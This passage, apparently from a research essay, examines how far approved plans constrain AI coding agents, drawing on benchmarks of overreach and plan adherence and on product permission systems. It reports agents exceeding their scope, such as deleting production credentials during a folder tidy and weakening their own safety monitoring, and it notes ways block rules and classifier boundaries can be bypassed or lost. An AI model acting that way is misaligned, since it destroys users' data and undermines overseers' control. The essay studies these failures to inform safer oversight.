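The agents' behavior changed even more than the checkers'. In 384 new runs with the added sentence, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. Qwen Code still left many tasks unfinished for other reasons.

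This is strong evidence that most of the errors came from missing information. It also answers much of the objection from shared norms. Many readers would consider some of the missing rules obvious, such as leaving other people's files alone, yet neither the agents nor the checkers reliably applied them. Other rules, such as the limit to one component, are not shared norms, and nobody could infer them from general knowledge of the trade.

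The rules added in the experiment were in plain English, so a step can become much more definite without logical notation if its content limits what the agent may change. Yang and colleagues took these rules from the benchmark's own answers, so every rule was complete and correct. They did not test partial or mistaken rules written by users. Some errors remained even with complete rules, because a language model still had to apply them.

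### The objection from competence

Another reply is that the wording is loose but this doesn't matter much, because a capable model will usually interpret it sensibly. People rely on good colleagues in the same way and rarely give them a list of everything they must not touch.

Lim and Neo's results lend this some support. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had another model continue it in ways that might tempt an agent to overreach. In one scenario, the user only asked how or why something worked, and the judges checked whether the agent changed anything. Across 900 such continuations, three recent models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 (least overreach) to 10 (most), and about seven in ten continuations received a 1. But the specific behavior that a scenario was designed to reveal occurred in anywhere from 1% to 94% of cases, depending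 on the scenario.

Even a sensible choice reflects the model's tendencies rather than the content of the plan. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two were trash, two belonged to the project, and one was the only copy of some production credentials. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands each kept a different set of files, and three of the four deleted the credentials. All four had the same request, so the differences came from the agents.

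An agent's behavior depends on the program that runs the model as well as on the model itself. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside several agent programs and found that it took out-of-scope actions in 1.1% of runs in one program and 27.7% in another. If the agent's usual reading of a step determined what the step permitted, opening the same plan in a different program or updating the model could change what the user had approved.

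The same researchers also tested the effect of changing only the text. When they removed an explicit statement of what the user consented to from the request, Claude Code's rate of overeager runs rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. (This figure is unrelated to the classifier's 17%.) The agent was equally competent in both conditions, so the change in the request caused the difference.

More capable judges don't reliably solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues resubmitted the original requests to a stronger model from each product's developer. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer many of the queries and the product treats a refusal as a block. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its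 safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

An agent's competence matters when someone is deciding whether to let it proceed. If the agent deletes remote copies in one run out of a thousand, a user may reasonably accept the risk. But the user can only use that rate to predict future runs, not to determine whether the agent violated the plan in the run where the remote copies disappeared.

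### How far any loosely fitting sequence counts

Even when wording is the only test, a sequence that loosely fits a step may not count as carrying it out. Competent readers would all accept some sequences, all reject others, and disagree about the borderline ones. For the branch step, they would all accept deleting the local copies of A and B, and all reject deleting the project's documentation. They would disagree about deleting the remote copies of A and B, or deleting C if nobody has worked on it for a year.

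The conclusion holds for the borderline sequences in one respect, because nothing in the plan excludes them. A cautious reviewer should therefore rely only on what would be true after every accepted or borderline sequence. The reviewer can expect the documentation to survive but cannot count on the remote copies. Even this is a judgment rather than a proof, because the boundaries of the borderline group are also vague.

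The conclusion goes too far in treating a borderline sequence of actions as one that counts as carrying out the step. If readers disagree about whether a step covers the remote copies, the user can't show from the wording alone that an agent broke the plan by deleting them, but the agent has no clear permission to delete them either. Anthropic's rule that unmentioned choices are unauthorized puts the burden of proof on the agent. The rule is sensible, particularly for irreversible deletions, but it comes from the company's policy, not from the plan.

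The conclusion also doesn't account for how small the borderline group can be. A step that names its target and excludes everything else leaves little to dispute, as does "cancel my job" when the user has only one. An agent can also shrink the group by asking the user. In the benchmark by Ji, Zhang and colleagues, agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, though the overall rate ranged from 1.7% of runs in one configuration to 44.5% in another. If the user replies "local copies only", deleting the remote copies is no longer borderline, because anyone who reads the exchange can tell that the agent must leave them alone.

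## How closely agents follow the steps they declare

Researchers can check whether an agent takes an action matching each step of its plan, and whether it follows the planned order. This is a much weaker requirement than refinement, because an action can match a step without having the right effects, but agents often fail to meet it.

### Plans that agents write for themselves

Oota and colleagues tested three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, on four benchmarks. They used 134 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. They also used 1,341 website tasks from Mind2Web, 204 from WebArena, and 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which draws on software projects on GitHub. Each model worked under three conditions:

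- *No plan.* The model chooses one action at a time in a *ReAct* loop.
- *Plan as text.* The model writes a plan, which then goes into the prompt of the same loop.
- *Enforced plan.* The model picks one of four kinds of plan, and an executor built for that kind controls the order of work.

A *predefined* plan is a fixed list, while a *sequential* plan can change after each step. A *hierarchical* plan divides the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers. A *search* plan consists of several candidate plans, and the executor tries each and keeps the best result.

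A rule-based program, the matcher, scored the runs whose plan existed only as text. It removes any text that does not specify an action, then compares the action and object in each remaining step with what the agent did. A run passes if every step matches an action and the matches occur in the planned order. Extra actions in between are allowed, so an agent that visits two countertops before it finds the mug can still pass. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, averaged over three repetitions.

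| Benchmark | Model | Average steps | All plans | 3 steps or fewer | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 6.2 | 27.4 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 6.1 | 23.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 7.6 | 21.5 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 4.8 | 44.6 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
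| Mind2Web | Qwen | 4.8 | 36.1 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma | 5.7 | 28.2 | 70.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 4.6 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | 4.8 | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma | 5.6 | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 5.1 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 24.7 |
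| WebArena | Qwen | 6.7 | 42.2 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
| WebArena | Gemma | 5.6 | 61.4 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 32.5 |

The paper's text and table differ in two places. The abstract's range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. The text also reports 65.6–69.1% for WebArena, with plans of 3.3 to 3.8 steps, while the table reports 42.2–67.9% and 5.1 to 6.7 steps. The table is more reliable because it breaks the results down by model and plan length. It also weakens the paper's explanation that WebArena scores are higher because its plans are short, since it shows them to be about as long as plans on the other benchmarks.

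Longer plans pass much less often. On ALFWorld, the pass rate falls from 36.5–49.6% for plans of four or five steps to 4.8–21.4% for six or seven. Part of this drop comes from length alone, because a single missed step fails the whole run. An agent that carries out each step independently with probability $p$ carries out all $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Qwen's 31.5% on Mind2Web plans of four or five steps corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.77, which predicts 19% for six or seven steps, compared with 17.9% in the table.

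The same calculation comes within about seven percentage points of the table's figure in ten of the twelve rows, so in most of these settings agents seem to miss any given step about as often in a seven-step plan as in a four-step one. The exceptions are Qwen and Gemma on ALFWorld, where the calculation gives 23% and 36% but the table has 9.5% and 4.8%. The kind of plan may explain some of this gap, since Gemma followed 49.4% of its sequential plans on ALFWorld but only 0.8% of its hierarchical ones, which averaged ten steps.

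A run can fail even when the agent acts reasonably. The agent had at most 24 actions per task, so it may have run out before reaching the last steps. It may also have skipped a step that turned out to be unnecessary. Matching every step in order makes little sense for plans that list alternatives, as search plans do, but few of the scored runs had such plans.

### A standard plan in four phases

Liu and colleagues studied plans that came from developers instead of the agent. They analyzed 21,120 runs in which SWE-agent, a program that fixes bugs in software projects, used GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch.

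Of the eight settings, one used the standard plan and one had no plan. Two left out a phase (reproduction or validation), and two added a phase (running the project's existing tests or summarizing the changes). Another put patching before reproduction, and the last repeated the standard plan every five steps.

A program labels each action with a phase. Opening a file is navigation, and editing the application's code is a patch. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction before the first edit and as validation after it. Running the project's existing tests is outside the standard plan. Validation can never come before a patch under these rules, so part of the order is fixed by definition.

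Let $\Phi$ be the set of phases in the plan, $m$ their number, and $L$ the set of phases that occur in the run. Let $\ell$ be the largest number of phases whose first occurrences are in the planned order. The compliance score combines three measures:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\Phi \cap L|}{|\Phi|} \qquad \text{order} = \frac{\ell}{m} \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup L|}$$

$$\text{compliance} = (\text{coverage} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}$$

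In one of the paper's examples, the agent starts with reproduction at action 1 and gets to navigation only at action 5. It first patches the code at action 8 and validates the patch at action 10. All four phases occur, so coverage is 1. Reproduction, patching and validation are in the planned order, but navigation comes too late, so order is 3/4. If no action falls outside the plan, fidelity is 1 and the score is

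$$(1 \times 0.75 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.91.$$

The agent did not fix the bug. In another example, the agent goes straight from navigation to patching and submits. Coverage and order are both 1/2 and fidelity is 1, which gives a score of 0.63 even though the agent did only half of the plan. An agent that follows the whole plan and also runs the project's existing tests has a fidelity of 4/5 and a score of 0.93. Running those tests is usually good practice, but it lowers the score nearly as much as navigating too late.

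The table below shows average scores with a reminder every five steps. The first number in each cell is for runs that fixed the bug, and the second is for runs that did not.

| Model | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 / 0.28 | 0.59 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.42 |
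| Devstral-small | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.91 |

The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added extra ones. DeepSeek-V3 often skipped phases but rarely added any. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction phase on easy bugs and to follow the plan more closely on hard ones.

A high score does not show that the agent was following the plan. When the researchers removed the plan, Devstral-small still went through the four phases in most runs, and GPT-5 mini still went through some of them. Liu and colleagues think the models learned these habits in training. A plan that conflicts with the habits is therefore a better test of whether the models follow it. When Devstral-small was told to patch before reproducing the bug, it still reproduced the bug first, and its order score was only 0.71 to 0.75. But the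 plan did have some influence, since GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently when the plan left that phase out than when they had no plan.

Runs that fixed the bug generally followed the standard plan more closely than runs that failed. The difference was statistically significant for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 but not for DeepSeek-V3. For GPT-5 mini, failed runs followed the plan more closely, but the difference was not significant. Removing the plan lowered every model's success rate, and a plan with a missing phase often lowered it further. DeepSeek-R1's results in the altered settings are hard to interpret because it often failed for an unrelated reason. For example, when the plan lacked the reproduction phase, it wrote tool calls in the wrong format in 349 cases.

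Reminders raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance but left the other models' compliance about the same. They improved every model's success rate. This fits the suspicion that a plan loses influence as other text accumulates in the prompt. SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark, and its problems are less likely to be in the models' training data. Compliance was 13% lower on it on average, but that comparison uses only 31 problems.

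Liu and colleagues do not recommend maximizing compliance. Each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs without the plan that it had not fixed with the plan. Much of this was due to chance, but in the cases that held up over repeated runs, the standard plan had often led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test and then keep changing its patch to pass that test.

### Whether judges agree

The two studies also differ in how well people agreed on the answers. Oota and colleagues had two people read 100 of the ALFWorld runs and decide, independently, whether the agent had preserved the structure of its plan. They agreed on 71 of the 100, but two people who often give the same answer will agree fairly often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, then

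$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.35, which implies that the two would have agreed on about 55 runs by chance, and that their actual agreement was roughly a third of the way from that number to perfect agreement.

Agreement between the matcher and each person was about as low, at 0.31 and 0.34. Oota and colleagues take this as a sign that the matcher has no large bias. They may be right, but agreement with two people who often disagree with each other is weak support. The percentages in their table are best read as rough estimates. The comparisons between short and long plans are probably more reliable, because both were scored by the same rules.

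Two members of Liu and colleagues' team labeled 320 actions by phase without seeing the program's labels. Agreement among the two people and the program was 0.99 by Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two raters. The explicit rules may explain this agreement. The rule for a patch refers only to which files the agent edited, whereas a line such as "Look around and identify the location of a pillow" leaves a reader to decide what counts as having done it.

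The rules probably do explain part of the gap, but the tasks also differed in other ways:

- *The size of the question.* The people who read ALFWorld runs gave one verdict on a whole plan, so a disagreement about a single step could change it. The people who read SWE-agent runs classified one action at a time.
- *The choice of cases.* Liu and colleagues took the first occurrence of each phase in 80 runs. That gives 320 actions only if every one of these runs contained all four phases, so the sample seems to have left out runs that skipped a phase. It also left out actions that belonged to no phase.
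- *The raters.* Two researchers who know a labeling scheme well are likely to apply it more consistently than people who are new to it.

One could separate these causes by asking the same people to judge the same runs twice, once with free-text steps and once with explicit rules. Without such a test, the difference between 0.35 and 0.99 suggests that defined steps are easier to check, but it does not measure how much the definitions help.

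A language model can also judge whether an agent follows its plan. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of judges for how well an agent's goal, plan and actions fit together. One scores plan adherence from 0 to 3, based on whether the actions match each planned step, including steps the agent revised along the way. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, prompted with a description of the agent and one or two examples that people had scored.

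On 59 test runs of a research agent, the adherence judge gave the same score as a person 86.4% of the time once the two middle scores were merged, and their scores had a correlation of 0.917 on the full scale. The judge's scores were fairly stable when it scored the same runs five times, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.827. These higher numbers are not comparable to a kappa of 0.35. The raw match rate, for example, includes agreement by chance, which kappa corrects for. One person scored the runs and another checked those scores, so there is no measure of how often two people working independently would have agreed.

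The judge was less precise when it had to find particular errors. It found 89.2% of the adherence errors that experts had marked, but only 52.3% of the errors it reported were on the experts' list. Jia and colleagues say that some of the others were real errors the experts had missed. A judge like this is useful for picking out runs that a person should read, but less suited to making the final decision about whether an agent broke its plan.

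### Executors that enforce the plan

If agents drift from plans in their prompts, developers can have a program dispatch the steps. Oota and colleagues compared this with the other two conditions. The table shows the percentage of tasks each method completed. "Matching executor" means the model chose a kind of plan and the executor for that kind ran it. "Best executor" is whichever of the four did best when used for every task.

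| Benchmark | Model | No plan | Plan as text | Matching executor | Best executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 91.8 (search) |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 53.5 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 79.6 (search) |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 11.2 | 15.3 | 56.0 | 60.0 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | 17.9 | 22.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 (hierarchical) |
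| SWE-bench | Gemma | 12.7 | 12.6 | 25.7 | 29.0 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 45.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 (search) |
| WebArena | Qwen | 33.2 | 33.8 | 40.4 | 57.7 (search) |
| WebArena | Gemma | 31.8 | 30.4 | 43.2 | 37.8 (hierarchical) |

On Mind2Web, no method completed more than 15% of the tasks.

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference to success, but using the executor for the kind of plan the model had chosen helped in eight of these nine rows. The paper's most striking result, a rise from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, compares the text plan with the search executor. With the executor that matched its chosen kind of plan, DeepSeek completed 72% of tasks.

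The search executor also tried several candidate plans per task, 3.35 on average, each in a fresh copy of the environment, and a judge then picked the most promising result. To measure the effect of the extra attempts, the researchers ran the loop without a plan three times and had the same judge choose a result. On ALFWorld, this raised DeepSeek from 44.0% to 52.6%, still far below search, so extra attempts explain some of search's advantage there but not most of it. On SWE-bench, the repeated runs did slightly better than search for both models in the comparison. Search also requires the ability to start again, which an agent loses if it deletes the only copy of a branch.

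These executors preserve the order of a plan by design, so Oota and colleagues did not score them with the matcher. But the executors often left the plan unfinished. On SWE-bench, the predefined executor completed every step in only 1% of tasks, and the hierarchical one in at most 0.5%. DeepSeek's predefined plans there averaged 4.8 steps, of which the executor completed 1.4. An agent that had the same plan as text and stopped at the same point would have failed the matcher. Agents follow text plans 12–68% of the time while executors always preserve the structure, but this difference is partly due to how success is defined in each case.

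On ALFWorld, the predefined executor finished 54–73% of its plans and the sequential one finished all of them. But the sequential executor can rewrite the remaining steps as it goes, so the plan it completes may not be the one a person approved.

Enforcement can go further if the plan consists of rules about tool calls. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write such rules in temporal logic, which describes what must happen before or after what. For example, the formula

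$$\mathsf{G}(\textit{search} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\textit{cite})$$

requires every search to have a citation at some later point. A program can score a finished run against a set of such rules without a judge. It can also check each proposed call before it runs, and block the call if it would break a rule. It cannot enforce a rule like the one above in this way, because the citation might still come later.

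Elkoussy and Perez tested seven open-weight models on generated procedures that required between 2 and 50 tool calls. Without enforcement, every model did worst on the overall order of the calls. Blocking a bad call with a warning improved compliance for five of the seven models and raised the share of correct answers by 1.9 percentage points on average. Agents could override a block by repeating the call, but rarely did. A stricter version, which ended the run after repeated violations, was the worst setting for four of the seven models because the agents had no chance to recover. Like decomposition methods, these rules determine whether an agent complied, but someone has to write them for each procedure.

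Developers can also train a model to follow plans. In *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 gave each action 2 points if it fully complied with the current step of a plan, 1 if it partly complied and 0 if it did not. The paper charts training progress for one model, with 8 billion parameters, and its scores rose clearly during the first stage. A model still judges compliance by interpreting the step's wording, so this kind of training teaches an agent to do what the judge accepts.

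### Results from stronger models

None of the models in the studies by Oota, Liu and their colleagues was at the frontier in late 2026, and most were small or old. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used stronger ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A planner gave an actor one subgoal at a time in grid-based games such as Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets. A language model judged whether the actor pursued each subgoal.

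The actor failed to follow a subgoal in 31.1% of the failed runs. In 85.0% of them, the planner and actor disagreed at least once about the state of the game, such as where a box was. A run could have both problems. These figures cover only failed runs, so they do not show how often the actor failed to follow a subgoal across all runs. Following a single current subgoal is also easier than keeping to a long plan.

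A benchmark on company policies suggests that strong models still have trouble following standing instructions. According to *LLM agents do not reliably follow company policies*, a Notes by Lex blog post about work by Panavas and colleagues, the best of 30 configurations used Claude Fable 5 and passed 36.2% of trials. A program checked the system's final state and failed any trial with an unmet criterion. In some failures, the agent followed an urgent, authoritative-sounding request instead of the policy. The agents received these policies from a company, so the result is only weak evidence of how well they follow plans they write themselves. Anthropic has also released a stronger model since then. Neither study shows how often a frontier agent carries out all the steps of its own plan.

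### What a matched step leaves open

Suppose an agent in the branch example writes a three-step plan: list the merged branches, delete the old local copies, and report the result. It lists the branches, deletes the local copies of A and B, deletes the remote copy of C, and reports. Every step matches an action in the right order, so the run would pass a matcher that ignores extra actions, like Oota and colleagues'. The run would also get a perfect 1 on a score like Liu and colleagues', with the phases "inspect", "delete" and "report", because deleting the remote copy of C belongs to the "delete" phase.

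Language-model judges could detect the extra deletion, but Oota and colleagues' prompt for judging adherence instructs the judge not to penalize extra actions unless they replace or prevent a planned step. Jia and colleagues have a separate judge for unnecessary actions, but it assesses waste rather than damage, and its scores matched a person's only 35.6% of the time on the three-point scale. Elkoussy and Perez's rules can forbid a particular call, but only if someone thought of it beforehand.

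An action can also match a step without accomplishing it. In one of Oota and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, one step of the plan is to put a pepper shaker in a drawer. The agent issues the command "put peppershaker 1 in drawer 1" and then "move peppershaker 1 to drawer 1", probably because the first command had no effect. The matcher compares commands with steps and does not check whether a command worked. Similarly, Liu and colleagues count any edit to the application's code as a patch, including one that makes the bug worse.

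Even an actor that pursues the right subgoal may misunderstand the situation. Li and colleagues found at least one disagreement about the state of the game in 82.9% of the runs with perfect adherence scores. In one Sokoban level, the actor thought a box was one column farther to the right than it was. It pushed right twice and got the box stuck, when it should have pushed right and then up.

The 82.9% sounds worse than it is, because a long run has many points where the planner and actor can disagree. With Claude Opus 5 in both roles, they disagreed at 26.5% of these points when they saw images and 9.6% when they read a text description. But the disagreements mattered. When a subgoal was impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol told the planner so in its first response only 0.4% of the time. When given the relevant facts about the game, it did so 94.5% of the time.

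An agent working on a repository could make the same kind of mistake. If the planner treats branch C as unfinished but the executor treats it as merged, the executor may delete C while faithfully following the step "delete the merged branches".

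## How much an approved plan rules out

Whether an agent breaks its plan by deleting branch C depends on which results the plan allows. A plan's *admitted set* contains all the concrete results that count as carrying it out. The smaller this set, the more a reviewer knows in advance about what the agent may do.

Let $\Omega$ be the set of all results that the agent's actions could produce, and $A(P)$ the admitted set of plan $P$. One can express what the plan rules out as a share of all results or in bits:

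$$\text{share excluded} = 1 - \frac{|A(P)|}{|\Omega|} \qquad\qquad \text{bits excluded} = \log_2 \frac{|\Omega|}{|A(P)|}$$

Each bit halves the number of results that remain. Bits are more useful than percentages for comparing plans that exclude nearly everything. A plan that excludes 98% of results leaves fewer than half as many open as one that excludes 95%, which is hard to see from the percentages.

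### Counting results for three branches

The following count is an illustration, not a measurement of any real agent. The repository has six copies of branches, and each can be kept or deleted, so there are $2^6 = 64$ possible final states, ignoring the order of deletions.

The earlier effect description, which deletes the local copies of merged branches and nothing else, admits one result. For the English step "clean up old branches", the number depends on how a reader takes it:

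- If "old" means merged and the agent treats A and B alike, it can delete their local copies, their remote copies or both. That makes 3 results.
- If any non-empty set of branches may be old, there are $2^3 - 1 = 7$ such sets. With the same three options for each set, that makes 21 results.
- If the agent may also choose differently for each branch, a branch can keep both copies, lose either one or lose both. That makes $4^3 - 1 = 63$ results, because only the result in which nothing disappears is out.

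| Meaning of the step | Results admitted | Share excluded | Bits excluded | Admitted results that lose both copies of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete local copies of merged branches, nothing else | 1 | 98.4% | 6.00 | 0 |
| "Old" means merged; same kind of copy for each branch | 3 | 95.3% | 4.42 | 0 |
| Any branches may be old; same kind of copy for each | 21 | 67.2% | 1.61 | 4 |
| Any branches may be old; kind of copy may vary | 63 | 1.6% | 0.02 | 16 |

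The last reading is far-fetched, because few developers would accept deleting the local copy of A and the remote copy of B as tidying up. But the gap between 3 and 21 comes entirely from the word "old", and both of those readings are plausible. A reviewer who knows that the team uses "old" to mean merged gets 2.8 more bits of information from the same sentence than one who doesn't.

Even the reading with three results doesn't guarantee that any particular copy will be deleted, because the agent may delete only local copies or only remote ones. It does guarantee that both copies of C survive.

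The count weights every result equally, but a reviewer would not. Sixteen of the 64 results lose both copies of C, so for someone who cares mainly about C, the last column of the table is more useful than the bits. Bits also measure how specific a plan is, not whether it is right. The plan "Delete both copies of C and nothing else" excludes all but one of the 64 results, which is 6 bits, and it could destroy the team's unfinished work.

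### Facts the step does not mention

A real repository contains much more than six copies of branches. Suppose the step does not mention $k$ other yes-or-no facts, such as whether each open merge request stays open, and the agent could change each one independently. Then there are $64 \cdot 2^k$ possible results. Let $a$ be the number of results the step admits for the branches alone.

Under a permissive rule, anything the step leaves out may change. Each of the $a$ results can then occur with any combination of the other facts, and the two factors of $2^k$ cancel:

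$$\log_2 \frac{64 \cdot 2^k}{a \cdot 2^k} = \log_2 \frac{64}{a}$$

Under a strict rule, which is the frame assumption, anything the step leaves out must stay the same. Only the original $a$ results remain:

$$\log_2 \frac{64 \cdot 2^k}{a} = \log_2 \frac{64}{a} + k$$

With ten extra facts, the loosest reading of "clean up old branches" excludes 0.02 bits (a 1.6% share) under the permissive rule and 10.02 bits (99.9%) under the strict one. A figure for what a plan excludes therefore means little without a list of facts and a rule for the ones the plan omits. Under the strict rule, an analyst could make any plan look restrictive by adding facts to the list. Comparisons between plans are safer. For example, the formal step excludes 1.6 bits more than the narrowest English reading under either rule, whatever $k$ is.

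It is not obvious which rule a user endorses by approving a plan. The strict rule fits ordinary English better, and it matches Anthropic's instruction to its classifier to treat the agent's own choices as unauthorized by default. A user who approved "clean up old branches" could reasonably complain if the agent also closed a colleague's merge request.

But nobody could apply the strict rule literally to a software project. According to Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, a plan in the company's coding agent typically has three to eight steps and lists the three to five most important files, which implies that there may be others. If every unmentioned change broke the plan, adding an import line to an unlisted file would break it.

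A compromise is to allow $j$ of the $k$ unmentioned facts to change because carrying out the step requires it. The plan then excludes

$$\log_2 \frac{64}{a} + k - j$$

bits. This is probably closest to what people mean when they approve a plan, but the plan doesn't determine $j$. The executor decides what the work requires, and it may take a generous view.

The defaults of Claude Code's auto mode are one version of this compromise. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent may change files in its working directory and install dependencies that the project already declares. A classifier blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, and from deleting any other lasting resource that the agent did not create and the user did not name. It makes sense to be lenient about changes that are easy to undo and strict about the rest. But these defaults apply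 to every plan, so a reviewer can't find them by reading the plan under review.

### What approval changes in the software

In most products, approving a plan switches the agent to a different mode. While Snowflake's agent is planning, it can read files, run commands such as "git status" and make read-only database queries. When the user clicks Build, the program gives the agent full shell access and lets it run any kind of database statement, attaches the plan as context and starts on the steps in order. The agent gets the same access whatever the plan contains, even if the plan is only to correct one heading.

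Salesforce's *Plan Mode* describes a similar switch in the company's coding agent, Agentforce Vibes, where clicking Approve Plan puts the agent into its normal working mode and starts the work. In the code editor Cursor, the user clicks Build to start coding, according to Cursor's *Plan mode*.

Microsoft's *Plan work with agents in VS Code* states the limits of approval most explicitly. It calls approving a plan and approving tool actions "separate decisions" and advises users to check the session's permissions before the agent starts. Depending on the session, a user may be able to approve the plan without running it, start the work, or let the agent continue on its own. A separate setting controls which actions need confirmation.

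In Claude Code, too, the same plan can lead to very different levels of supervision. If the user started the session with permission checks disabled, the approval prompt offers a mode with no further prompts in place of auto mode. In interactive terminal sessions where that mode is available, the program does not block edits during planning, so the agent can make them before the user approves the plan.

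Approval can also leave the executor with less information than the planner had. Claude Code has an optional setting that lets a user approve a plan and clear the planning conversation in one step. In VS Code, a user can attach a saved plan to a new session, which passes on the plan but not the whole conversation. Suppose the user explained during planning that "old" means merged, but the plan says only "clean up old branches". A reviewer who remembers the conversation expects one of 3 results, but the plan given to the new session allows any of 21.

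To guard against this, Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineering teams, sensibly recommends revising the plan until a colleague who never saw the conversation could implement the change from the plan alone. For the branch step, a colleague would have to ask what "old" means and which copies to delete, so the plan should answer both questions.

### What permissions and sandboxes exclude

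Permissions and sandboxes limit an agent regardless of its plan. Let $B$ be the set of results they allow. The agent can reach any result in $B$, including any that the plan rules out.

Suppose the user has a rule that blocks deleting any remote copy. Only the three local copies can then be deleted, so $B$ contains $2^3 = 8$ results and the rule excludes 3 bits. It would exclude the same 3 bits if the plan were "update the documentation". The table shows how many results remain under both the rule and the plan.

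| Meaning of the step | Admitted by the plan | Also allowed by the rule | Bits excluded by both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete local copies of merged branches, nothing else | 1 | 1 | 6.0 |
| "Old" means merged; same kind of copy for each branch | 3 | 1 | 6.0 |
| Any branches may be old; same kind of copy for each | 21 | 7 | 3.2 |
| Any branches may be old; kind of copy may vary | 63 | 7 | 3.2 |

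If everyone agrees that "old" means merged, the rule makes the English step as specific as the formal one. If they don't, the local copy of C is still at risk. One can't simply add the rule's 3 bits to the plan's 4.4, because the rule and the plan exclude some of the same results.

The two kinds of exclusion also differ in strength. A program blocks the remote deletions, while only the model's interpretation of the step protects the local copy of C.

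OpenAI's *Sandbox* separates two such controls in Codex, the company's coding agent. The sandbox sets technical boundaries, such as which files a command can change and whether it can use the network. The approval policy determines when the agent must ask before crossing them. In the standard arrangement for local work, Codex can edit workspace files and run routine commands without asking, and actions inside the boundary get no extra review. Users set both controls in the permissions menu or a configuration file, not in a plan. A sandbox that cut off the network would protect the remote copies, but it could not distinguish a merged branch from an unfinished one.

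Claude Code's blocking rules have a related weakness. They match the text of a command, so an agent might reach the same result with a command that the rules don't cover. A user can also state a boundary in conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the boundary, but it rereads the boundary from the transcript each time, so the boundary can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a blocking rule for anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

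A permission check sometimes requires more detail than the approved plan contains. To clear a block in auto mode, the user has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough because it doesn't name a branch. By this standard, approving "clean up old branches" should not permit deleting a remote branch, even if the reviewer wanted that.

### The case for plan review

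Plan review is stronger than the branch count makes it look, because all 64 results concern the branches. An agent could do many other things to a project, and even a loose step rules out most of them. For example, a user who asked for a fix to the login page will notice if the plan is about cleaning up branches.

A reviewer can also catch a poor approach or excessive scope. In an example from Microsoft, a user wants a product-list service to return its results in pages. The sample feedback on the plan is to keep the current response format, leave the user interface alone and add a check for older clients. Addressing these points takes much less work before the agent has written code that depends on a new format.

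Reviewers may have to ask about alternatives. According to *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, Claude Code's planning prompt in December 2025 called for a plan containing only the recommended approach. Anthropic's lesson for engineering teams suggests asking which options the agent rejected, which step is riskiest and what the change could break.

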